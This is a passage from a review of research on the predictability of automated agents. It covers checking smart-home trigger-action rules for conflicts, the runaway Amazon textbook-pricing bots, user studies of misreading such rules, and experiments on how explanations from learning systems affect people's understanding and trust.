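The household also wants the porch light or the floodlight to be on whenever the camera is on. Suppose the evening begins with the camera off and the floodlight on. After any two of the three routines run, the home still meets this requirement. For example, the evening and 1 a.m. routines leave the floodlight on. But running all three leaves the camera on and both lights off. Menezes and colleagues criticise an earlier tool, TapChecker, for comparing routines only in pairs, which can miss such conflicts.

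Routines can also run at the same time, and their commands can then mix in any order that keeps each routine's own commands in sequence. For R routines with k commands each, the number of possible orders is:

(Rk)! / (k!)^R

With three commands in each routine, it grows like this:

| Routines | Pairs of routines | Possible orders of commands |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 20 |
| 3 | 3 | 1,680 |
| 4 | 6 | 369,600 |
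| 5 | 10 | 168,168,000 |

The devices may also start in any combination of settings. Thirty devices with four settings each have 4^30 combinations, or more than 10^18. A computer checking a billion per second would take over 36 years to check them all. Most routines in a home never touch the same device, so these figures count what could happen rather than what usually does, but a guarantee has to cover the rare combinations too.

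### Checking rules against a requirement

Termination and confluence are general properties, and a user is more likely to care about something specific, such as keeping rain out of the house. In model checking, a person supplies a requirement and a model of the system, and a program determines whether the model can ever violate the requirement.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AutoTap*, apply this approach to trigger-action rules. Their main example is the rule "if it begins to rain, close the window". It looks sufficient, but another rule or a member of the household could open the window while it is already raining. AutoTap lets the user state the requirement itself, that rain and an open window should never occur together, and then writes or repairs the rules to meet it. It works in three steps:

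1. It builds a model of the devices, the weather and any existing rules. Here the model has four states, because it is either raining or dry and the window is either open or closed. Events such as "rain starts" lead from one state to another.
2. It translates the requirement into a formula in linear temporal logic, a notation for what must always or never happen over time, and finds every event that leads from an acceptable state to a forbidden one. There are two: rain starts while the window is open, and the window opens while it is raining.
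3. For each of these events, it adds or changes a rule so that the system leaves the forbidden state at once. In this case both rules close the window.

Zhang and colleagues show that the resulting rules meet the requirement and do not change any behaviour that already met it. Without the second condition, a rule could keep out the rain by keeping the window shut in all weather. They tested AutoTap on 158 sets of requirements that people had written correctly, and it produced rules for 157. The remaining set required an oven door to be closed and locked as soon as a particular person entered the kitchen, but AutoTap could respond to an event with only one action. When requirements conflict, such as a window that must always be open but never while the air conditioning is on, AutoTap reports that no rules can satisfy them.

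The guarantee doesn't cover states that a rule immediately ends, because AutoTap treats them as harmless. The window can still be open in the rain for the moment before the rule closes it. Ignoring such states caused a failure in another test, in which Zhang and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into working rules. One altered rule set the thermostat to 81°F whenever it went above 80°F, although the user wanted it never to exceed 80°F. The proof that forbidden states are brief depends on the rules eventually stopping, but this rule triggered itself endlessly, so AutoTap treated every forbidden state as temporary and didn't repair the rule.

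Users still have to state the right requirement, because AutoTap will enforce it as written, and they may leave something out or write something they don't mean. They also depend on whoever wrote the device descriptions. AutoTap's model doesn't account for a window motor that jams or takes a minute to respond, so the proof doesn't cover either case.

Menezes and colleagues designed their own checker, Knox, for routines with several commands. They prove that checking routines exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to run in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Knox checks each combination of how far the routines have got, rather than every order of commands. A routine with three commands has four such positions, so five of these routines have 4^5 = 1,024 combined positions, compared with 168 million orders. At each combined position, Knox marks the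 devices whose state the routines leave uncertain and checks the requirement against the worst case for them. If the requirement still holds, no order of commands can break it at that position.

This caution causes some false alarms. If a requirement mentions the same device twice, Knox may make two worst-case assumptions that can't both be true, such as an air conditioner being both on and off. But it catches every violation that its model allows. The model assumes that the devices and the hub that controls them never fail, and that only a command can change a device's state. It therefore doesn't cover a person turning off the porch light at the wall switch.

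### Links outside the rules

Some rules interact through the physical home in ways that don't appear in any rule's text. *SHACR* (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, 2026) describes an apartment with three sensible rules. One sends a robot vacuum to clean every day. Another marks someone as present when the motion sensor in the entrance detects movement. The third unlocks the front door during the day when someone is present. If the vacuum crosses the entrance during the day while the apartment is empty, it sets off the sensor and the door unlocks.

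If a checker draws a triggering graph from the text of these rules, the graph has no arrow from the vacuum to the motion sensor. Missing arrows can also undermine a proof of termination. In another example from Marghalani and colleagues, a heater warms a room until a motorised window opens, the room cools and the heater comes on again. The heater rule mentions temperature and a heater, and the window rule mentions temperature and a window. Unless the checker is also given the facts that heaters warm rooms and open windows cool them, it finds no cycle and wrongly reports that the rules will stop.

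SHACR therefore adds a map of the home that records where each device is and what it affects. Marghalani and colleagues tested it on 203 rules from 70 apartments, using a language model to identify the conflicts. The model scored 0.59 without the map and 0.79 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of conflicts found with the share of alarms that were correct. Adding worked examples to the model's instructions raised the score to 0.95. These results measure detection and are not a proof, but they show how much of the relevant information was missing from the rules. Somebody also has to keep the map up to date, because plugging a camera into a different socket can change how the rules interact even if nobody edits them.

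### Two pricing rules on Amazon

In other cases, the missing rule belongs to somebody else. In April 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology lab at Berkeley went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Eisen (2011) reports in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that there were 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. The other new copy cost $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*.

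Eisen watched the prices for more than a week and worked out the pattern. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of a seller called bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Multiplying the two gives the growth in each round:

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.26843

Both prices therefore rose by about 26.8% a round and doubled roughly every three rounds. If bordeebook starts at price P, its price after n rounds is P × 1.26843^n.

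The published prices fit this closely. Dividing $2,198,177.95 by $1,730,045.91 gives 1.270589, as it should. Applying the rules for two rounds from bordeebook's first known price gives $3,536,675.16, 41 cents below the price Eisen saw at the end of the next day. Eight more rounds from the price he saw give about $23,698,700, or $44 above the actual peak of $23,698,655.93. The day after the peak, profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97, again 1.270589 times as much. From there, the same two rules would have passed the old peak in 51 rounds.

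Each seller could easily predict what its own rule would do. If the rival charged $100, profnath would ask $99.83, and if the rival's price never changed, profnath's wouldn't either. But neither seller could work out from its own rule where prices would go, because that depends on the product of the two multipliers. Prices rise without limit if the product is above 1 and fall towards zero if it is below 1. Had profnath charged three-quarters of bordeebook's price, the product would have been about 0.95, and prices would have fallen by about 5% a round even though bordeebook's rule was unchanged.

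The two rules form a cycle in a triggering graph, much like the rules for salaries and allowances, but each seller had only its own half of the graph. The other half wasn't completely hidden. Eisen never saw either seller's software, yet he worked out both multipliers from public prices and could then forecast them to several digits. The sellers could have done the same, but apparently nobody was checking. (Why bordeebook would charge more than its rival is less certain. Eisen's guess is that it didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if someone placed an order.)

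If bordeebook had capped its price at $200, the spiral would have ended with bordeebook at $200 and profnath at $199.66. Bordeebook could also have proved from its own rules, without knowing anything about other sellers, that its price would never exceed $200.

### Inspection, replay and proof

Explicit rules let users inspect an agent's complete instructions, as long as the software shows them all, including the order in which the rules run and what counts as a trigger.

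The user can also replay events. Rules that involve no randomness always give the same result from the same starting state and the same events in the same order. A user who finds the manager's invoice in Finance can rerun that morning's mail with the order of two rules reversed to see whether the invoice would have stayed in the inbox. This requires a log of the order of events and, for the 30-day archive rule, their dates. The user can replay events with a learning agent too, but only if someone has saved its state. Rerunning Monday's mail through Maes and Kozierok's mail agent would require the weights and stored cases it had on Monday.

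A checker can prove facts about every situation that a model covers, including ones that have never occurred. These proofs are most secure when they concern only the agent's own actions, such as never exceeding a spending limit or never deleting mail, because nothing outside the agent can make them false. A proof about a result, such as a dry floor or a locked door, also depends on every device, person and outside program behaving as the model assumes. If someone gives the same mail rules to a language model as instructions, they can't prove from the rules what the agent will do, because the text no longer determines its actions.

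## Experiments on whether people can predict explicit rules

The argument for showing users an agent's rules assumes that people who read a rule can predict what it will do. Researchers have tested this mostly with home automation, because its rules are short and nearly everyone knows what lights, doors and thermostats do. Many of the experiments imitate IFTTT ("if this then that"), an online service where people make trigger-action rules by choosing a trigger and an action from menus.

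### Events, states and lasting actions

Huang and Cakmak (2015) point out in *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming* that a rule beginning "if it is raining" doesn't specify when the action will happen. The action could happen when the rain starts or at any time until it stops, because "it is raining" is a state, which stays true for a while, rather than an event like "it starts raining", which happens at one moment.

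Actions also differ in how they end. Sending an email is instantaneous, and brewing coffee takes a few minutes and then ends by itself. But a light that a rule turns on stays on until a person or another rule turns it off. When a rule combines a lasting action with a state, people may expect the action to end when the state does.

Huang and Cakmak asked 42 people about the rule "If it is snowing, then turn the thermostat to 75 degrees F". On their reading, the rule acts once, when the snow starts, and the thermostat then stays at 75°F. The answers were:

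| When the thermostat goes to 75°F | What happens when the snow stops | People |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as it starts snowing | It stays on | 20 |
| As soon as it starts snowing | It turns off | 13 |
| At any time while it is snowing | It stays on | 7 |
| At any time while it is snowing | It turns off | 2 |

Fewer than half gave the intended answer. The 15 people who expected the heating to turn off would have kept paying for it after the snow stopped. Their answer is wrong only by convention. A platform could just as sensibly turn the heating off when the snow stops, and users can't tell from the rule which convention applies.

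In an earlier experiment, Huang and Cakmak showed rules to 60 people, 54 of whom had never heard of IFTTT, and asked when each action would start and end. For "if it turns 10:00 am", 53 expected the action at exactly that moment. For "if it is raining", 18 expected it as soon as the rain began. For "if it is between 3:00 and 4:00 pm", only 4 expected it at 3:00, while 46 thought it could happen at any time in the hour. Thirty-six people said a light would stay on if a rule had turned it on at 10:00 am, but only 18 said so if the trigger was rain. People agreed most about rules that combined one event with one state, such as a doorbell ringing while it is raining, and 85% of answers about these rules matched the researchers' interpretation.

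### Writing rules that work

The 42 people also wrote rules, using an interface like IFTTT's that allowed several triggers. One task was to have the home send them an email on days when they got to work by 9 a.m. Twelve people wrote a rule that worked, while half of the 42 wrote one with the triggers "I arrive at work" and "it turns 9:00 am". Because both triggers are events, that rule sends the email only if the person arrives at exactly nine, so someone who arrives at 8:50 doesn't get one.

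Another task was to keep the thermostat off unless the outside temperature fell below 40°F. Thirty-three people wrote a rule to turn the heating on but no rule to turn it off again, and only six wrote both.

Other results are more encouraging. In a study by Ur and colleagues, cited by Huang and Cakmak, people wrote the requested rules correctly about 80% of the time. Huang and Cakmak chose their own tasks to cover different combinations of events, states and lasting actions, so their error rates probably overstate how often people make mistakes with everyday rules. *Language and Temporal Aspects* (2023) cites an analysis of 1,590 smart home programs, 77.9% of which needed only one trigger and one action.

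People also make mistakes about time in rules they write for their own homes. *Automation Configuration in Smart Home Systems* (2024) describes bugs in automations for Home Assistant, an open-source system. Some users who want a rule to apply overnight give it two conditions, "after sunset" and "before sunrise". Home Assistant applies both to the same calendar day, so the first holds from sunset to midnight and the second from midnight to sunrise. No time satisfies both, so the rule never does anything.

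### A catalogue of mistakes

Palekar, Fernandes and Roesner (2019), in *Analysis of the Susceptibility of Smart Home Programming Interfaces*, drew on earlier research to list nine kinds of mistake:

| Mistake | Example | Can software catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Two events | "If I arrive at work and it is 9am" | Yes, and it can forbid the rule |
| Two states | "If the door is open and the light is on", which leaves the timing unclear | Yes, and it can forbid the rule |
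| No reversal | A rule turns the lights on at 6 p.m. and nothing turns them off | Yes, but the user may want this |
| Conflict | One rule locks the doors at night and another unlocks them when someone comes home | Yes, but the user may want this |
| Chain | A rule sends the user an email, which triggers a rule about new email | Yes, but the user may want this |
| Leak | A rule posts private messages publicly on Facebook | Yes, but the user may want this |
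| Outside influence | Any stranger's Instagram photo from the area turns on a light | Yes, but the user may want this |
| Missing trigger | The porch light goes off at 11 p.m. even when the user is still out | No |
| Missing action | A rule locks the front and back doors but not the basement door | No |

Palekar and colleagues then checked eight commercial platforms, including Amazon Alexa, Google Home and IFTTT, as of January 2019. SmartRules and Stringify blocked rules with two events or two states. Otherwise, a platform prevented a mistake only if it lacked the feature that made the mistake possible. Users could forget to reverse an action on all eight platforms.

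Missing triggers, which software can't reliably detect, may be very common. Nandi and Ernst (2016) built a program that infers from a rule's action which triggers it needs. It found too few triggers in 80% of the 96 rules they tested, which people had written for openHAB, another open-source system. The program had no information about what each person wanted, so some of those rules may have suited their owners anyway.

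People also have to notice such faults when they read a rule. In *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming*, Brackenbury, Deora and colleagues (2019) identified ten kinds of bug, many of them similar to those in the table. They grouped the bugs into control flow (which rules run, and in what order), timing, and mistaken expectations, such as the belief that an action will undo itself. They showed 153 people a series of rules, half of which contained a bug, and asked what would happen. For most kinds of bug, people predicted the faulty rules less accurately than the sound ones, so reading a rule is a less reliable check when the rule has a bug.

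### Predicting a door lock

Rules for the same device can conflict. In *Toward User-Centric Feature Composition for the Internet of Things*, Zave, Cheung and Yarosh (2015) proposed writing each feature of a device separately and having the software settle conflicts by priority. Yarosh and Zave later asked people to predict the behavior of a smart door lock with four features and three rules for settling conflicts between them.

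One question in Yarosh's *87% of People Got This Question about Their Door Lock Wrong!* is whether the front door is locked or unlocked when a driver has come home with a car full of groceries and is still carrying them in five minutes later. Of the people asked, 87% gave the wrong answer. Nobody got every question right, and the person who came closest was a lawyer. Yarosh thinks people expect an automatic lock to err on the side of staying locked, even when an unlocked door would be more convenient.

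The 87% comes from a single question, so it isn't an estimate of how often people would misjudge a lock they use every day. But the errors can't be due to a long list of rules, because there were only three for settling conflicts. In *More than skin deep* (2011), 54 people wrote rules about who could access what, some of which conflicted. Changing how the system settled conflicts significantly changed how accurate people were in five of the six tasks.

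### Comparing two sets of rules

Anyone who edits a rule needs to know what the edit will change. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Trigger-Action Programs Through Novel Visualizations of Program Differences*, give the example of Alice, who wants her front door locked whenever she is asleep and whenever it is night. She has three rules:

1. When Alice falls asleep, the door locks.
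2. When night falls, the door locks.
3. If someone unlocks the door at night while Alice is sleeping, it locks again.

These rules look right, but the door stays unlocked if someone unlocks it while Alice is awake at night or napping in the afternoon. She can fix this by splitting the third rule in two, one for when she is asleep and one for when it is night. Another version adds conditions to several rules and reads quite differently, but behaves exactly like the corrected one.

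Zhao and colleagues asked 107 people to do six tasks that involved choosing between such versions. Each person used one of five displays:

- the rules alone
- the rules side by side, with differences in the text highlighted
- flowcharts of the situations in which the versions behave differently
- questions about what should happen in those situations
- statements of what is always or never true under each version, such as "the front door will always be locked while Alice is asleep"

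For short, simple sets of rules, the plain list was enough. In the three tasks with longer sets, which had at least six rules, some with three or more conditions, at least two of the displays that showed behaviour led to significantly more correct answers than the plain list. The flowcharts helped when there were only a few differences to look at, and the always-or-never statements helped when the user's goal was general, such as having only one appliance on at a time.

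When a version had no always-or-never property to report, some people thought the new displays were broken, and a few concluded that the two versions were the same. Across all five displays, people got an average of 2.9 out of 6 tasks right, even though two of the tasks were yes-or-no questions that a guess would get right half the time. People who used the plain list made more mistakes on the long sets but were about as confident as everyone else, so their trust was poorly calibrated.

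Stepping through the rules may also help people understand them. *Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules* (Corno, De Russis and Monge Roffarello, 2019) presents a tool that points out possible problems in a set of rules and simulates the rules step by step. In an exploratory study, the tool helped 15 people find and understand problems, but the study was too small to show how large the benefit is.

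### Checking rules that software has written

A language model can turn a plain request, such as keeping the house warm when it snows, into a trigger-action rule. If the home system stores and runs that rule, the result is a rule-based agent, and a checker can prove the same things about the rule as about a handwritten one. The user no longer has to write the rule but must judge whether it is right.

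*Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) studied this kind of judgement using rules from a logic solver rather than a language model. Thirty people each did five tasks in which they moved around a simulated house, saw an automation go wrong and tried to correct its rules. In one task, a blind opened while the occupants were asleep. Ten people edited the rules by hand, and the other twenty told the software which action was wrong and then chose from the corrections it proposed.

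People did poorly when they edited rules by hand. Five of the ten got the easiest task completely right, which only required changing the time in a rule, and no more than two did so on each of the other four tasks. A tutorial had explained that "if" introduces an event and "while" a condition, but people still confused the parts of a rule in 21 of the 50 attempts, and none of those attempts fully succeeded. Some added "while the clock is 10pm" to a rule so that it would also run at ten, but the addition meant the rule would almost never run. One person wrote a rule to arm the alarm at 11 p.m. while the gate was closed, and expected it to close the gate as well.

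Knowing how to program could be a hindrance. Seven people gave up on a garage door task because they were determined to use a loop, which these rules don't allow. Six of them had programming experience. They could have solved the task with one rule that closed the door when an infrared sensor stopped detecting anything.

People did much better with the proposed corrections. Those who showed the same confusion about the parts of a rule reached a completely correct fix in 26 of 43 attempts with proposals, compared with none of 21 by hand. People can therefore often pick out a good rule without fully understanding it. But in 10 of the 100 attempts with proposals, participants rejected every correct proposal. One woman turned down a rule that would have kept the blind closed because she thought its extra "while" condition would make the blind open more often.

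Misreading was also much more common with proposals, occurring 46 times in 100 attempts, compared with once in the 50 attempts without them. For example, people read "office" as "outside", or "above" as "below". Zhang and colleagues suspect that people read rules less carefully when they haven't written them. The software could also show what each correction would have done in the past, but people looked at this in only 9 of the 100 attempts.

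People are likely to misread rules from a language model in the same ways, since these misreadings depend on the reader rather than the rule's source. The success rate may not be the same, because the solver fitted its corrections to a record of what had gone wrong in the house. A language model that has only the user's request could produce a rule that fits the wording of the request but not what the user intended.

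### Which mistakes better design could remove

People confuse events and states largely because everyday English uses "if" for both. Huang and Cakmak suggest having people write "when" for events and "while" for states. A platform could also reject rules that contain two events, show users when an action will start, and offer a second rule to undo any lasting action. A single condition for "at night" would eliminate the Home Assistant problem.

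Some evidence suggests that such changes help. Zancanaro and colleagues (2022) found that people got better at spotting faulty rules when given an explicit description of how the system evaluates rules. A second, observational study suggested that "when" and "while" help people tell the two kinds of trigger apart. But people in Zhang and colleagues' experiment still mixed up "if" and "while" after a tutorial, so new words may reduce the confusion without ending it. Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro (2025), in *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible*, were still investigating which wording works best for people who don't program.

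Better wording will do little to prevent mistakes caused by the number of rules. Each rule about Alice's door is clear by itself, and someone would notice the gap only by considering all three together with the times when she is awake at night or asleep by day. *Toward User-Centric Feature Composition* observes that even experienced programmers find sets of independent rules hard to reason about, and suggests grouping related rules into one module that keeps track of the device's current state. This would leave fewer separate parts to consider, but someone would still have to decide what each module should do.

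Another approach is to let users state what they want and leave the checking to software. In a user study of AutoTap, one such tool, novices made significantly fewer mistakes when they stated requirements than when they wrote rules. *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming* (McCall, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested 447 people on a range of scenarios. Over 90% wrote a suitable requirement in some scenarios, but nobody did in others. Participants also didn't always object to the patterns that checking tools flag as undesirable.

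It is uncertain how far these results apply to real homes. Huang and Cakmak's second experiment took about 20 minutes and Zhao and colleagues' took about an hour, and most of the rules were new to participants. A household that lives with the snow rule for a winter will probably learn that the heating stays on. It will also accumulate more rules than these experiments used and forget why it wrote some of them.

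## Experiments that vary what a learning system explains

A learning system has no written rules to show its users, so its designers must choose what to tell them. They could show a past example, a list of influential words or the whole calculation, or they could explain nothing and try to make the system more accurate. Researchers ran experiments on these choices between 2007 and 2018. Each system made one decision at a time, such as which folder to put a message in or which song to play next. These systems were far simpler than today's language-model agents, which made it easier to change one property and observe the effect.

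### Predictability against accuracy

Shneiderman had argued that even occasional surprises put people off adaptive software. Gajos, Everitt and colleagues tested a related claim in *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces* (2008) by varying a toolbar's predictability separately from its accuracy.

Twenty-three people used a modified version of Microsoft Word. The screen showed a picture of a button, and they had to find and click that button. An extra toolbar in the top right corner held copies of eight buttons, which could spare them from searching the menus. Its contents changed as they worked, but the original buttons stayed where they were.

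Each person did four sets of 60 clicks. In two sets, the toolbar held the eight most recently used buttons, a policy that most people worked out for themselves. In the other two, its contents changed at random. The researchers fixed the sequences in advance so that, under either policy, the toolbar contained the right button 50% of the time in one set and 70% in the other. The ratings in this table are on a seven-point scale:

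| | Random, 50% | Random, 70% | Predictable, 50% | Predictable, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds to finish the set | 196 | 176 | 199 | 177 |
| Use of the toolbar when it had the right button | 69% | 89% | 73% | 84% |
| "I knew when" it would have the right button | 1.95 | 2.64 | 3.24 | 4.24 |
| Felt in control | 3.19 | 4.27 | 4.41 | 5.05 |
| Found it frustrating | 4.23 | 2.55 | 3.50 | 2.73 |

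Greater accuracy cut the time by about 10% and led people to use the toolbar more often when it could help them. Predictability had no significant effect on either. Accuracy and predictability both improved satisfaction overall and made people feel more in control. Accuracy also made the toolbar less frustrating and more useful, while predictability gave people a better idea of when to look at it. People were faster and less frustrated with the random toolbar at 70% accuracy than with the predictable one at 50%.

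This counts against Shneiderman's view, but only where a surprise delays the user by a second or two. The toolbar never acted for anyone, and a person who didn't see a button there could still find it in its usual menu. The result also depends on how much accuracy improved, and Gajos and colleagues left open how small a gain would still be worth the loss of predictability.

People also assumed that the random toolbar was trying to guess what they needed, even though they often described its behaviour as random.

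### Rules, keywords and similar messages

Maes and Kozierok expected past examples to make good explanations. In 2007 Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues, in *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning*, compared examples with two alternatives. They took 122 messages from the mailbox of an employee at Enron, the energy company, who had sorted them into four folders: Personal, Resume, Bankrupt and Enron News. Two learning programs then sorted the messages, and 13 students with no background in computer science checked the results on paper. Each student saw three types of explanation:

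- **Rules.** One program learned an ordered list of if-then rules from the employee's filing. The explanation put the rule that had applied at the top, for example that mail from a certain sender goes in Resume, and listed the other rules below it.
- **Keywords.** The other program learned a weight for each word in each folder. It added up the weights of the words in a message and chose the folder with the highest total. The explanation listed up to five words that counted most towards that folder and up to five that counted most against it.
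- **Similarity.** This explanation came from the same word-weight program. It showed the past message that had done most to raise the score, with the important shared words highlighted.

The first program was a learning system like the other, and nobody wrote its rules by hand. The rules were readable but not always sensible. One put a message in Personal if it contained none of the words "Enron", "process", "term" and "link".

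Nine of the 13 students said they understood the rules best, three chose the keywords and one chose the similar messages. Stumpf and colleagues also asked them where each program would put a new message. Nearly everyone was right after seeing rules or keywords, but only four were right after seeing similar messages.

The students' preferences were less one-sided. Seven liked the rules best, and three chose each of the others. Some enjoyed the similarity explanation because it opened with "Wow!" and sounded conversational, although these qualities gave them no information about how the program worked.

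Past examples did poorly in this experiment, but it was a harsh test of Maes and Kozierok's idea. Their mail agent compared each new message with stored ones. The program tested here added up word weights, so a similar message only loosely illustrated what it had done. The students were also reading a stranger's mail, whereas a mail agent's user might recognise the old message and remember why they filed it there.

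The programs also differed in accuracy. The program with rules matched the employee's filing for 75% of the messages, and the program with word weights did so for 60%. Stumpf and colleagues found no statistical link between accuracy and the students' ratings, but with 13 people they could easily have missed a real link.

Clearer explanations did not lead to better filing. The students could overrule the programs, and after their corrections 71–72% of messages were in the folder the employee had chosen, whichever explanation the students had seen. The program with rules had done at least as well on the full set of messages without the students' corrections.

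### How much of the mechanism to explain

Erickson doubted that describing a complex statistical system would help its users. *Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people could learn how such a system works. The study used a music recommender, AuPair, that let people start a radio station by naming an artist and then adjust it by specifying what to prefer or avoid.

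All 62 participants had a 15-minute tutorial on the controls. Thirty had another 15 minutes on how the recommender worked. They learned, for example, that it compared artists by the words people used to describe them and gave unusual words more weight than common ones. Someone who knows this can work out that "Merseybeat" will steer a station more effectively than "oldies".

Everyone then answered six multiple-choice questions about how to get the recommender to do something, such as play more music by artists similar to the Beatles. The researchers calculated a score for each person:

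score = sum over the six questions of (correctness × confidence)

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Confidence runs from 1 to 4, depending on how many options the person could rule out. Total scores range from −24, for someone always certain and wrong, to 24, for someone always certain and right.

The people who had the longer tutorial scored significantly higher both before and after using AuPair at home for five days. Neither group's scores changed significantly, so using the recommender did not teach people how it worked. It did make the group with the shorter tutorial more confident. Their average rating of how sure they were of their account of the system rose from 4.5 out of 7 on the first day to 5.25 on the last. The other group's went from 5.6 to 5.3, so the two groups ended up about equally confident, although the group with the longer tutorial understood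 the system better.

So 15 minutes of teaching can give ordinary users a useful picture of a statistical system, which Erickson doubted. But the participants learned from a researcher with slides and demonstrations, which most software doesn't provide. The longer tutorial had no significant effect on how satisfied people were with the playlists. People whose understanding improved most during the five days were more likely to say that adjusting the recommender had been worth the effort, but differences in improvement accounted for only about 7% of the variation in people's answers. This correlation doesn't show that better understanding caused the difference in answers.

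In a later experiment, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues replaced the teacher with printed explanations and varied their soundness and completeness (*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, 2013). An explanation is sound to the extent that it is true of the system, and complete to the extent that it covers the whole system. If a mail agent weighs both the sender and the subject line, telling the user only that it considers the sender would be sound but incomplete. Telling them that the sender alone decides the folder would be unsound.

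This recommender chose artists by finding 15 people with similar tastes among about 200,000 listeners. It then put each candidate song through 100 decision trees, which are branching series of tests on features such as tempo and loudness. For Nirvana's "Breed", 93 of the 100 trees predicted that the listener would like it. Seventeen people with no background in computer science each received one of four versions of the explanation:

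| Version | Reason given for each song | Other information |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | A sample of the 100 trees | All 15 similar listeners, the program's certainty and a flowchart of the whole process |
| Medium on both | One tree that imitated the 100 | Ten similar listeners and the program's certainty |
| Sound but incomplete | A sample of the 100 trees | Five similar listeners |
| Complete but unsound | A single feature, such as loudness | All 15 similar listeners, the program's certainty and the flowchart |

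After each song, a researcher asked why the program had recommended it. Kulesza and colleagues expected the fullest version to overwhelm people and the medium version to work best. But people with the fullest version got three of the four highest scores for understanding, and most people with the medium version scored near the bottom. People with the sound but incomplete version also did poorly. The real trees were hard to follow, and people who saw them expressed about twice as many doubts and questions as the others. Seeing the whole process seems to have helped people make sense of the trees.

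People with the complete but unsound version understood fairly well how the program chose artists, but three of them trusted their explanations less than anyone else in the experiment did. One complained that the explanation kept returning to loudness and never mentioned energy "or like, anything else". The program did consider other features, as she suspected. This is a problem for Erickson's suggestion of a "fictional" model, because people may notice that the model isn't true.

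The groups had only four or five people each, so a few unusual participants could have produced these differences. A researcher also asked participants about every song, which gave them a reason to read explanations, such as the flowcharts, that people might ignore when listening at home.

### Trust after a disappointing result

People's understanding of a system and their trust in it can change separately. In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec describes a university class in which some students had a harsher grader than others. They were relieved when the instructor promised to correct the grades statistically, but upset again when they saw the original and adjusted grades side by side.

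In 2016 Kizilcec reproduced this situation in an online course where learners graded each other's essays. An algorithm combined the grades for each essay and corrected for graders who were harsh, generous or inaccurate. Each of 103 learners saw one of three versions of the result. Kizilcec then asked how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was and how far they trusted their peers to grade fairly, and averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6:

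| What the learner saw | Trust if the grade was lower than expected | Trust if it was about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| The grade | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| The grade and how the algorithm worked | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| The grade, how the algorithm worked, each peer's grade and the adjustments | 2.77 | 3.89 |

"Lower than expected" means that learners had given their own essay over two points more than the algorithm did. These learners trusted the system less than the others did if they saw only the grade. The gap disappeared when learners also saw an explanation of the procedure, but it returned when they saw the individual grades as well. The explanation made no significant difference among learners who got roughly the grade they expected.

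Kizilcec concludes that designers should provide neither too little information nor too much. But the trust score combines several things, including confidence in other learners, and does not measure whether anyone relied on the system. The experiment also did not compare trust with the accuracy of each grade. The explanation described the procedure as a correction for bias, which could reassure a learner whose grade was wrong as easily as one whose grade was right. An explanation that calibrates trust should affect these two learners differently.

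Trust can also differ from acceptance, which is a person's willingness to take a particular suggestion. Kizilcec cites an experiment by Cramer, Evers and colleagues in which explaining why a system had made a recommendation led people to accept more recommendations but did not raise their trust in the system. A person might take one suggestion because the reason for it appeals to them, without wanting to rely on the system next time. Kulesza and colleagues add that these explanations made people believe they understood the system, but that the experiment did not measure whether they did.

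### Clear models and missed mistakes

Seeing how a system works should help people notice when it goes wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) describes experiments that tested this with several thousand people, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Some saw how the model calculated its result, and others saw only the result.

People who could see how a model calculated apartment prices were less likely to correct its large mistakes, even though seeing the calculation should have helped them spot the cause. For example, a model that adds a fixed amount for each bathroom will set far too high a price for a tiny apartment with three bathrooms.

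The researchers also asked people to guess what the model would predict, a task they call simulation, which is close to what predictability means for an agent. People could simulate a clear model more easily if it used only a few facts about each apartment. But people who saw a clear model with eight facts were the worst at simulation, and their own price estimates were also the least accurate. For them, transparency seems to have reduced predictability. The researchers noticed this only when they reexamined their first two experiments, so it is weaker evidence than a result they had set out to test.

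### Why an explanation might do harm

One possible cause is overload. People have limited attention, so they may overlook the three bathrooms while they study the weights. The last apartment experiment tested this by making the unusual details harder to miss for some participants. Among participants who did not get this help, those with a clear model again corrected fewer large mistakes.

The 2013 music experiment seems to contradict this, because the people who were given the most to read understood the most. But they had up to two hours, and a researcher asked them about each song. Overload probably depends on how much time and attention people have, as well as on how much they see. A user who glances at an agent's message between other tasks has much less time and attention than the people in the experiment did.

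An explanation can also reduce trust by exposing errors. A learner who sees that one peer gave the essay 9 and another gave it 4 has a reason to doubt the result. Kizilcec could not tell whether exposed errors or information overload caused the loss of trust. Learners said they understood the system better when they saw only the procedure than when they also saw the individual grades, which suggests that the extra figures confused them. But Kizilcec notes that people with disappointing grades may have blamed the system for being hard to understand to protect their pride.

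The learners who got the grades they expected saw just as many figures and did not lose trust, so the figures were probably not confusing enough to lower everyone's trust. But these learners also had less reason to read the figures. A better test would show everyone the same number of peer grades and vary whether the grades agreed. If trust fell only when the grades disagreed, overload would be an unlikely cause.

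Losing trust because of an exposed error may also be the right response. If the peers' grades vary widely, a learner who becomes more doubtful is better calibrated than before.

Seeing a calculation may also make people overconfident. They may feel that they understand it, or that someone must have designed it carefully, and so check its results less. Like overload, this could explain why people with a clear apartment model missed its mistakes. A very short explanation could help tell the two causes apart, because it should not overload anyone but could still make people overconfident. Drawing attention to unusual details should help overloaded people most, but it might also reduce overconfidence in the model.

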